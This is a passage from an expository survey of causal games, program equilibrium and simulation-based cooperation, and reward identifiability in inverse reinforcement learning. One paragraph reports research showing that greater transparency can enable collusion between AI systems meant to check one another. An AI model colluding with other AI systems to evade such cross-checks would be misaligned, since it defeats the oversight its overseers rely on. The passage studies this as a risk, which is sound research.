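Mishra and colleagues apply the result to taxes and rewards that steer players towards a desired outcome, and to players who gain an advantage by committing to a policy in advance. Two of those colleagues, James Fox and Michael Wooldridge, also co-wrote the 2023 paper, and the applications are to the design of safe AI systems, so this is an extension by the original research group.

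### Earlier and parallel work

Others had combined causal models with games before Hammond and colleagues, who regard a framework called settable systems as the closest to theirs. Settable systems can represent optimisation, equilibrium and learning, but the modeller has to specify how agents choose their actions and settle on one equilibrium. A causal game leaves the choice of equilibrium open, so the modeller can ask what holds across all equilibria. In 2019 Mauricio Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues defined another kind of causal game, in which players choose actions without knowing the causal model that produces the outcomes. Hammond and colleagues describe it in a footnote as essentially a Bayesian game (the standard model of players with private information) and as more restricted than their own.

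Gonzalez-Soto later co-wrote *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), a guide for practitioners. The three co-authors credit both frameworks with allowing causal interventions in strategic settings, and they take their definition of an extensive-form game from Hammond and colleagues. They use military deterrence as a running example and explain what information an analyst must collect for each type of model. None of them worked on the 2023 paper, and they state no AI safety aim, so causal games have reached the survey literature through outside authors. But game theorists have used extensive-form games, whose definition they borrowed, for decades. They also say that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited, which they hope to change with the guide.

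Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), a group in the Netherlands, connect causal models to games differently in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*. They start with a structural causal model, specify which of its variables are agents' choices, and convert the model to a concurrent game structure. This is a graph, common in logic, whose nodes are states of the world and whose edges are combinations of the agents' actions.

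In an example from Kerkhove and colleagues, a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, a detector senses it, and an automatic driving assistant brakes. If the detector had failed, the assistant would not have braked and the car would have crashed, so the detector's signal was a cause of the safe outcome. In the corresponding game, the detector had a strategy that would have led to a crash, given how the other agents behave in the causal model. They prove that this correspondence between causes and strategies holds in general for the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation. The result connects responsibility for what a group caused with responsibility for what it could have prevented.

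The AAMAS paper cites Hammond and colleagues as taking a game-theoretic approach to a similar translation, whereas its own approach is based on logic and has no utilities. The citation is background from a relevant field, and the paper's result builds on Halpern's work instead of on causal games.

### Columbia's rival framework

The most substantial response came from Elias Bareinboim's causal inference group at Columbia, though the group's 2026 survey of causal reinforcement learning does not mention the safety researchers' incentive theorems. In *Counterfactual Rationality*, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim (2025) propose "causal game theory". They are interested in why people who follow their instincts sometimes do better than people who reason strategically.

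They distinguish three kinds of action, one for each level of Pearl's hierarchy of observation, intervention and counterfactuals. An *instinctive* action is whatever the player would naturally do, under influences she may be unaware of. An *interventional* action overrides her instinct with a deliberate choice, as in ordinary game theory. With a *counterfactual* action, the player notices what she is instinctively about to do and takes that into account in deciding whether to do it.

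Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each stay silent or betray the other. How long they serve depends on their choices and on circumstances neither can observe, such as the quality of their lawyers and the mood of the judge. Each prisoner's circumstances are bad with probability 0.6, independently of the other's. Averaged over these circumstances, the payoffs form a standard prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner gets −1.0 if both stay silent and −1.9 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets −0.5 and the other gets −7.0.

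The circumstances also influence the prisoners' instincts, in a way that differs between two versions of the story. In the first, both prisoners judge their situation well, so their instinct is to stay silent in good circumstances and betray in bad ones. If both follow their instincts, neither is punished. In the second, both judge their situation badly, and their instincts are reversed. If both follow their instincts, each gets about −2.4, which is worse than if both had betrayed.

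The two versions have the same payoff table for deliberate choices, so ordinary analysis of that table cannot show whether the prisoners should trust their instincts. The following table adds the other strategies for the version in which the prisoners are bad judges. Each entry is the payoff to a prisoner who uses the row's strategy against the column's strategy. The game is symmetric, so swapping the two strategies gives the other prisoner's payoff.

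| | Follow instinct | Stay silent | Betray | Oppose instinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow instinct** | −2.4 | −1.2 | −8.9 | −7.7 |
| **Stay silent** | −2.6 | −1.0 | −7.0 | −5.3 |
| **Betray** | 0 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| **Oppose instinct** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both prisoners start by following their instincts. The first starts to think strategically and betrays, which raises her payoff to 0 and lowers the other's to −8.9. The second then betrays too, and they reach the usual bad equilibrium, where each gets −1.9. But the second prisoner can do better by noticing her instinct and doing the opposite, since a reliably wrong instinct is as informative as a reliably right one. The first then does the same. Both get 0, and neither can gain by changing strategy.

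Maiti and colleagues prove that this can happen with any payoff table. They construct two causal games that agree with the table when players act deliberately, but in which following instinct does better than Nash equilibrium in one game and worse in the other. Both games include a hidden variable. In the first, a player gets a large bonus if her action matches this variable and a penalty if it doesn't. In the second, the bonus and penalty are reversed. They cancel out on average for a player who ignores her instinct, but a player who follows an instinct that matches the hidden variable gains in the first game and loses in the second.

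Having more options can leave a player worse off. In another example from Maiti and colleagues, one player gets 0 if she cannot use counterfactual actions, because the other player then follows his instinct. If she can use them, she would exploit his instinct, so he stops following it and both end up with −1. Maiti and colleagues therefore add a preliminary game in which the players choose which kinds of action to allow themselves. They call the result a *causal Nash equilibrium* and prove that one always exists. This helps a player only if the others believe that she has given up the excluded actions, which may be hard to arrange in practice.

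According to the abstract, these strategies "dominate" those of standard game theory. The theorem shows only that if the preliminary game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, no player can gain by switching to a different kind of action on her own. This follows almost immediately from the definition of an equilibrium.

ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has since accepted *A Causal Approach to Game Theory* (2026), which has almost the same abstract. The group has also extended the framework to games with several moves in *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026), which tests it on Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker with three cards. In their version, a player's card affects her body language, which affects her opponent's intuition. Players who took their intuition into account made money over repeated games against opponents who used the standard equilibrium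 strategy.

### Does the criticism apply to causal games?

In their March 2026 paper, Maiti and Bareinboim call MAIDs "fundamentally associational", meaning that the arrows show only probabilistic or informational dependence. This is a fair description of MAIDs as Koller and Milch introduced them in 2001. Hammond and colleagues also classed MAIDs as associational models in 2023, and gave this as a reason for developing causal games. A causal game by definition supports interventions, and a structural causal game also supports counterfactuals, so the criticism does not apply to either. The March paper refers to Hammond and colleagues only in a footnote, which says that the group's earlier paper discusses the limitations of their approach. The March paper also claims in its abstract to generalise MAIDs, but the theorems in its main text compare its approach only with extensive-form and Markov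 games.

The earlier paper's objection, in an appendix, is more serious. Maiti and colleagues point out that structural causal games assume independent noise and so exclude unobserved confounding, where a hidden factor influences both an action and its payoff, as the hidden circumstances do in the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that somebody acting on instinct does not know why she acts as she does, and that a model with independent noise cannot represent her.

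This objection does reach causal games as Hammond and colleagues define them. However, one can often avoid the problem by adding the hidden factor to the diagram. For each prisoner, one could draw

Circumstances → Instinct → Choice → Payoffs
Circumstances → Payoffs

Here the prisoner observes her instinct but not her circumstances, so she still doesn't know where the instinct comes from. The remaining noise is independent, as a structural causal game requires. A prisoner who observes a yes-or-no instinct has four deterministic decision rules, which are the four strategies in the table above. In this model, opposing her instinct is an ordinary Nash equilibrium strategy. Fixing her decision rule so that she copies her instinct models a purely instinctive player, and deleting the arrow from Instinct to Choice models a player who ignores her instinct.

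Maiti and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that instinct differs from ordinary information because a player does not automatically observe it and because its possible values are always the same as her possible actions. These differences are real, but neither prevents an analyst from treating an instinct as a signal once the player has noticed it. Maiti and Bareinboim now do this themselves in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, a technical report from May 2026, where one algorithm computes equilibria by solving a Bayesian game in which each player's private information is her instinct.

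The difference matters more when the analyst is working from data. To draw the diagram above, she has to know that the hidden circumstances exist and how they affect the payoffs. The Columbia group has a method for learning the payoff table without measuring those circumstances. During a trial period, both players note their instincts and then act at random. Each player can see her own instinct, both actions and the payoffs, but not the other player's instinct. For each combination of her instinct and the two actions, the payoffs are a mixture of distributions, one for each instinct the other player might have had. If these distributions are different enough, she can separate them and work out the payoff table. With 100,000 simulated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the method recovered the payoffs to within about 0.1. Hammond and colleagues assume that the game's probabilities and payoffs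 are already known, so their framework has no equivalent method.

The Columbia papers are evidence that specialists in causal inference consider the combination of causality and games worth studying, but not that they use the safety researchers' results. The 2025 paper cites causal games to explain why it takes a different approach, and its proofs do not depend on them. The May 2026 report cites neither Hammond and colleagues nor Koller and Milch. The Columbia group also calls its own sequential framework "causal games", so the term now refers to two different kinds of model.

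## Games between programs that can read or simulate each other

In the games described so far, players may see one another's moves but must infer one another's strategies. If the players are computer programs, each may be able to read the other's strategy, because the strategy is the code. Game theorists knew by the 1980s that this could make cooperation possible where it otherwise fails. Safety researchers later looked for ways to make that cooperation less fragile.

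### Cooperation between identical programs

The standard example is again the prisoner's dilemma, now without instincts or hidden circumstances. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs that choose their actions, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

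Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in every finite game. The payoffs that program equilibria can produce are exactly those that are feasible and give each player at least her minimax value, the most she can secure when the others try to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that value is 1. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, they get 1.8 and 3.8 respectively, so a program equilibrium can sustain this agreement even though it is unfair. Game theorists call such results folk theorems and already had similar ones for games that the same players repeat indefinitely.

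The scheme is fragile because the programs must match character for character. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Daniel Filan (2026) in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that an extra space would break it. Two people who wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly defect against each other.

### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this program and copies the opponent's simulated move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

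The table gives the average payoff to the row program when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. "Matcher" is Tennenholtz's program and "Simulator" is Oesterheld's.

| | Matcher | Simulator | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matcher** | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Simulator** | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Against a simulator, a constant defector gets 5 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, an average of $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$, while another simulator gets 3. Defecting only some of the time also yields less than 3, because an opponent that cooperates with probability $p$ averages $1.4 + 2.5p - 0.9p^2$, which rises to 3 at $p = 1$. With these payoffs, two simulators are in equilibrium as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3. Above that, a player does better against a simulator by defecting occasionally.

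Two programs that simulate each other and copy the result will both cooperate if each has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately instead of simulating. Without that chance, the simulations would never end. When one program cooperates immediately, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on up to the real players. The chain averages nine simulations and has about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 50.

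The simulator still cooperates with an opponent written in another language, as long as that opponent cooperates with it. Oesterheld also showed how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs that play the one-shot game and inherit properties of the original strategies.

### More than two players

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both opponents. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each program then starts 1.8 new simulations on average, each of which starts 1.8 more. If $h$ is the probability that a program ever finishes, then

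$$h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)h^2,$$

and the relevant solution is $h = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or one in nine.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses simulating one randomly chosen opponent instead. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where defecting punishes everybody, but fails when a player has to punish one particular opponent. A player who simulates Bob and sees him defect can't tell whether he defected unprovoked or was punishing Carol because she defected when he simulated her.

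Their solution is for the programs to share a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program does the following:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. Call this count $T$.
2. If $T = 0$, it makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, so that they find themselves at counts $0, 1, \dots, T-1$.
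4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and responds to that history.

The simulations are at most $T$ levels deep, so the programs halt. If they store results instead of recomputing them, the expected running time is also manageable. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem under which these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than her minimax value.

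Without shared randomness the folk theorem fails, as an example with three pirates shows. Each gets 10 gold pieces if all cooperate, but a lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can stop her only if both hire lawyers, which gives everyone 9. If one pirate programs herself to defect three-quarters of the time, each of the others sees her defect in simulation at most three-quarters of the time. Their simulations are independent, so both hire lawyers at most nine times in sixteen. At that rate she averages 10.75, more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. If they punish her by defecting instead, she still gets more than 10.

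Cooper and colleagues proved that this problem affects every program that learns about the others only by simulating them, unless it can punish them by refusing to halt. No such programs can keep all three pirates honest without shared randomness. But the folk theorem still holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from every player's action.

### Cooperation by proof

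Programs can also reason about each other's code instead of comparing it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied idealised agents that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. No computer could run these agents, because they search through infinitely many proofs.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gave a version that a computer can run. Critch's program, FairBot, searches every proof of up to $k$ characters, cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. For large enough $k$, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. One would expect both searches to fail, because each copy seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists,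 all of whom initially got this wrong.

The reason is a relative of Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic. Löb's theorem implies that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. Write $\Box_n\, p$ for "some proof of $p$ has at most $n$ characters". For any computable $f$ that grows fast enough, there is a threshold $\hat k$ such that

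$$\vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k)\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \vdash \forall k > \hat k,\; p(k).$$

Let $p(k)$ be the statement that two FairBots with limit $k$ cooperate. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If a proof of $p(k)$ exists within the limit, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes $p(k)$ true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 by examining the code.
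3. By the bounded theorem, it can therefore prove $p(k)$ for every large $k$.
4. The system proves only true statements, so the programs do cooperate.

Critch's cooperation theorem applies to two programs even if their code and search limits differ. It requires that each program cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and that each program's search limit be large enough and increase suitably with the length of its opponent's code.

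Proof is harder to use in practice than simulation. Searching all strings of up to $k$ characters takes time exponential in $k$, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network. Simulating the network only requires running it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, finds that a simulating program and a proof-based one can cooperate.

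*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open: what happens when FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, plays a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent will defect? In a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Each program therefore finds its proof exactly when the other does, so they must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while the other program cooperates and gets 0. The paper's results were checked with the proof assistant Lean.

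They also studied programs that see only part of each other's code. If each player can change what her program does without changing what the other program sees, program equilibria without randomisation lead only to outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game, so transparency is useless. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a warning, because cooperation in their model represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

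### Paying to simulate

In the work described so far, all the programs can examine one another without any deduction from their payoffs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers a game where only one player can simulate the other, and doing so deducts an amount from its payoff.

In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system made by a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and she loses her investment. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank. Simulation lets her pay $7,000 to find out exactly what the system will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she would have no reason to pay. In the new equilibrium, she simulates the system five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while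 Bobble defects 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

If the price fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six. Her simulation rate has to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the price doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. But Bobble would defect only 1% of the time.

They proved that if a player gives up only a little payoff to simulate the other, every *generalised trust game*, apart from those with certain ties in the payoffs, has an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players. In a generalised trust game, both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. For example, two partners could run a profitable business, after which one protects his share of the money with a password.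 If the other could easily simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money, so he would never agree to the partnership.

In general, it is computationally intractable to decide whether simulation will create a new equilibrium that both players like at least as much as every old one. But if a game's payoffs have no special relationships, such as ties, and the payoff a player gives up to simulate is small enough, an algorithm can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

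These results assume that Alice can predict even the system's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so simulation reveals only the probability of each action. In its version of the trust game, Alice gains 20 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. If she finds that it cooperates 99% of the time, she will still trust it, so Bob has an incentive to lower the rate until she is barely willing to, at about 83%. At that rate, she expects to gain nothing from trusting the robot, so she can't recover the cost of simulating it. She therefore never simulates, and cooperation breaks down.

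They proved that this kind of simulation can never make both players better off if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. Simulation can help if Alice can also choose to trust the robot only partially. Suppose partial trust would gain her 10 or lose her 25. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, she would switch from full to partial trust, which would be worse for Bob. So Bob usually keeps the rate at 88%, and both can profit if simulation takes few resources.

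### A simulation that both players watch

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that shows both AI agents a simulation of their interaction before they act. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level there is a small probability, say 1%, that the device does not run another simulation, which prevents an infinite chain.

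The agents cannot tell whether they are real, and they care only about real payoffs. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma above and cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. If she defects and is real, she gets 5. If she defects in a simulation, the agents one level up see it and defect, as does everybody above them, and the real payoff is 1. Her average payoff from defecting is $0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.04$, compared with 3 for cooperating.

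Kovarik and colleagues proved that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the game indefinitely, with the deepest simulation as the first round and reality as the last. If the device runs another simulation with probability $p$, then round $k$ (counting from zero) is the real one with probability $p^k(1-p)$, which is the weight that round $k$ has in a repeated game with discount factor $p$. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, including its unfair equilibria. The result requires that the agents cannot recognise a simulation, which the researchers acknowledge may be hard to achieve in practice.

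### How far safety motivated the work

Program equilibrium originated outside AI safety. Tennenholtz was interested in software agents that act for people on the Internet, such as automatic bidders on eBay. R. Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein had described similar programs earlier.

The proof-based work has much closer ties to safety. The 2014 paper came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation in Berkeley that also supported Critch's research. Critch presents the theorem as an early step towards understanding how automated reasoners will interact, and compares it to Thomas Schelling's use of simple games to study nuclear deterrence.

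The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on severe risks from advanced AI, hosts Oesterheld's paper, though the abstract mentions neither safety nor AI. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes program games as a model of what could happen when different parties deploy AI systems. The 2023 paper on simulation and the one by Cooper and colleagues acknowledge funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures and a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety. Both are mostly about trust and cooperation between AI agents, with little about catastrophe. Duclaux and colleagues make the most explicit link to safety, naming alignment as their main application.

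### Who uses the results

Specialist journals published both of the main results on robust cooperation. Oesterheld's paper appeared in *Theory and Decision*, and Critch's bounded theorem appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Most later work appeared at general AI conferences. IJCAI accepted the 2023 paper on simulation, and AAAI published *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

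Economists and computer scientists had built on Tennenholtz's *Games and Economic Behavior* paper before Critch and Oesterheld, so safety researchers were joining an existing literature. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working paper from the Kellogg School of Management, discusses program equilibrium alongside legal contracts and price-matching guarantees. Lance Fortnow extended the model to programs whose payoffs shrink the longer they run. In *Program equilibrium* (*International Journal of Game Theory*, 2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge developed an approach in which programs reason about one another.

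Fewer people have used the robust versions. The clearest case is a 2020 paper on machine learning in program games by Adrian Hutter, who did not write the original paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which Oesterheld co-wrote, describes Hutter's paper as the only published work of its kind known at the time and reports that it assumes programs with the structure Oesterheld proposed. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend Oesterheld's program to more players and to private information. Jesse Clifton had earlier written a research agenda on conflict and advanced AI, so this is better evidence of use within safety research than outside it.

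Other recent papers address the subject but don't clearly depend on these theorems. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, test language models in games between programs, but use Tennenholtz's definition of equilibrium. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) cites Critch, Oesterheld and the 2014 paper, and thanks a researcher at Groningen for an introduction to computational game theory. The mathematics database MaRDI lists one item related to *Robust program equilibrium*, but such a database will miss many computer science papers.

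Economists do not appear to have taken up the robust programs. One reason may be that Tennenholtz had already determined which payoffs program equilibria can achieve, and the new programs achieve no others in his setting. They improve on earlier programs by cooperating with a wider range of opponents, but game theory has no standard measure of that. Oesterheld recalls that when Cooper and colleagues presented their paper at AAAI, a game theorist found it strange that nobody had formally defined this kind of robustness. Oesterheld agrees that it remains an intuitive idea, unlike trembling-hand perfection, which has an exact definition.

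## What behaviour can reveal about a reward function

A program can predict what another program will do by simulating it, without knowing what the other program's designer wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) researchers start from similar knowledge, a record of an agent's behaviour, and try to infer the agent's reward function.

Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. The reward function is therefore *partially identifiable*, which means that even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. This left open, for each kind of data, which candidates remain and whether the differences between them matter.

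### Potential shaping

One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent now gets a bonus for entering a state with high potential but has to pay it back later. Suppose an agent can stay in a room or move to the other one, the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and the potentials are 0 for room A and 10 for room B. Shaping then changes the rewards as follows:

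- Moving from A to B gains $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$.
- Moving from B to A loses 10.
- Staying in B loses 1, since $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$.
- Staying in A gains nothing.

It looks as though the agent now has a reason to go to B, but it doesn't. If it moves from A to B and stays there for good, it gains 9 and then loses $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. If it moves to B and comes straight back, it gains 9 and then loses $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. An agent that starts in B loses 10 whatever it does, either all at once by leaving or in instalments by staying. In general, all the potentials cancel except the first:

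$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same constant. The agent's choices stay the same, so an observer cannot tell from them whether the reward includes the potentials.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which other changes to a reward function behaviour cannot reveal. One of these, which they call *$S'$-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 5. Redistribution also allows any reward for a step that can never happen.

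They proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. In other words, these changes and their combinations are invisible, and every other change alters the policy. One can see why from the ratio of two action probabilities:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q^\star(s,a) - Q^\star(s,a')\big].$$

An observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is overall. That leaves one free number per state, which is its potential. Once we choose these numbers, the values $Q^\star$ determine the average reward for each action, and only redistribution remains. The same theorem holds for demonstrators who maximise causal entropy. (If $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the rewards is ambiguous too, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves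 the policy unchanged.)

An optimal demonstrator reveals less than one who makes mistakes. Suppose every step that ends in room B earns 1 and every step that ends in room A earns 0. An optimal agent goes to B and stays there. It would do the same if steps ending in B earned 0 and steps ending in A earned −1,000. Since it never makes a mistake, we can't tell how much reward it would lose by making one. A Boltzmann-rational agent in room A with $\beta = 1$ would stay there 27% of the time under the first reward function and practically never under the second.

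The exact result for optimal behaviour is that a new reward function $R_2$ is indistinguishable from the original $R_1$ if and only if one can assign each state a value $\Psi(s)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R_1$. One can therefore give the states any values one likes, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and make every other action worse by any amount. This assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action, so that an observer can recognise ties.

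Skalse and colleagues also covered data in which people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. For each kind of data, the table lists the changes to a reward function that cannot be detected even with unlimited data. It omits changes to rewards for steps that never happen.

| Data | Undetectable changes |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any that keep the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximal-causal-entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution |
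| Exact returns of complete courses of events | Shaping with zero potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Shaping with equal potential in every starting state |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete courses of events | As in the previous row, and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None |

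In the noisy comparisons, the person is more likely to prefer the option with the higher return but sometimes makes mistakes, with probabilities given by the same formula as for a Boltzmann-rational agent. The last row is the most surprising, because enough noisy comparisons would determine the reward for every possible step. This is possible because the comparisons can include a single step against an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the person prefers the step 73% of the time and $\beta = 1$, its reward must be 1.

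Comparisons are less informative when the person making them never makes mistakes, because they show only which option is better, not by how much. Suppose an agent can take a payment of 4 or a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. A person who never makes mistakes ranks 10 above 4 and 4 above 0, and would rank the outcomes in the same order if the best one were worth 6 instead of 10. But the gamble is worth 5 on average if the best outcome is worth 10, and 3 if it is worth 6, so the agent should gamble only if it is worth 10.

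The advantage of noise depends on unlimited data and on people making mistakes at exactly the assumed rates, so it doesn't follow that engineers should prefer careless judges. Skalse and colleagues point out both conditions, and real judges are unlikely to meet the second.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

An engineer may not need to know the true reward function. If she only wants to compute an optimal policy, any reward function with the same optimal policies is good enough. Skalse and colleagues express this by treating both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. Let $f(R)$ be the data that reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be what the engineer wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if, for the true reward function $R^*$ and any candidate $R'$,

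$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

The same comparison ranks the sources of data. One source is at least as informative as another if every change to the reward function that leaves the first source's data unchanged also leaves the second's unchanged. Boltzmann-rational behaviour ranks above optimal behaviour, so it is always sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. The noisy comparisons in the table are also always sufficient for this, but the gamble shows that noiseless comparisons of fragments may not be.

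Some sources cannot be ranked against each other, because each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Knowing $Q^\star$ rules out shaping but not redistribution, because each value is an average over what might happen next. Knowing the exact return of each trajectory rules out redistribution between possible outcomes but not all shaping, because the return does not show when the reward arrived. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone.

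Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere and the agent moves from A to B by pressing a button. A learning algorithm could attribute the shaped reward to actions and conclude that pressing the button in A is worth 9, which fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. If the button then breaks, so that pressing it leaves the agent in A, a robot trained on the inferred reward would press it forever for an inferred return of 90, although the true return is zero.

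The original formula for shaping avoids this mistake, because the potential stays at 0 if the agent stays in A. But pressing the button never left the agent in A while the button worked, so the data do not determine the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, then for any number, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that number as its average reward. The result covers all data computable from $Q^\star$, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

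This is a worst case, since a particular algorithm might still choose a sensible candidate. It also assumes that the reward can depend on the state that follows an action. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can still cause problems, as the broken button shows.

### The economists' version of the problem

Economists had studied much of this problem decades earlier. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, and an economist tries to infer her preferences from her choices. In a well-known example from 1987, John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines.

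Economists usually assume that a person chooses optimally but knows things the economist doesn't. A commuter who normally takes the bus might drive on a day when she has a headache, so her choices look random to anyone who doesn't know about the headache. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that if these hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard assumption in economics, the model is equivalent to maximum causal entropy with a matching bonus for randomness. The same rewards lead to the same choice probabilities in both models, so no record of states and actions could show which one is right.

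Such data do not determine the rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this discovery to work by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller in 1993, Rust in 1994, Ng and colleagues in 1999, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly how much the data leave undetermined. So for one of the main behavioural models in IRL, economists had largely worked out what behaviour can reveal about rewards before most IRL researchers studied the question.

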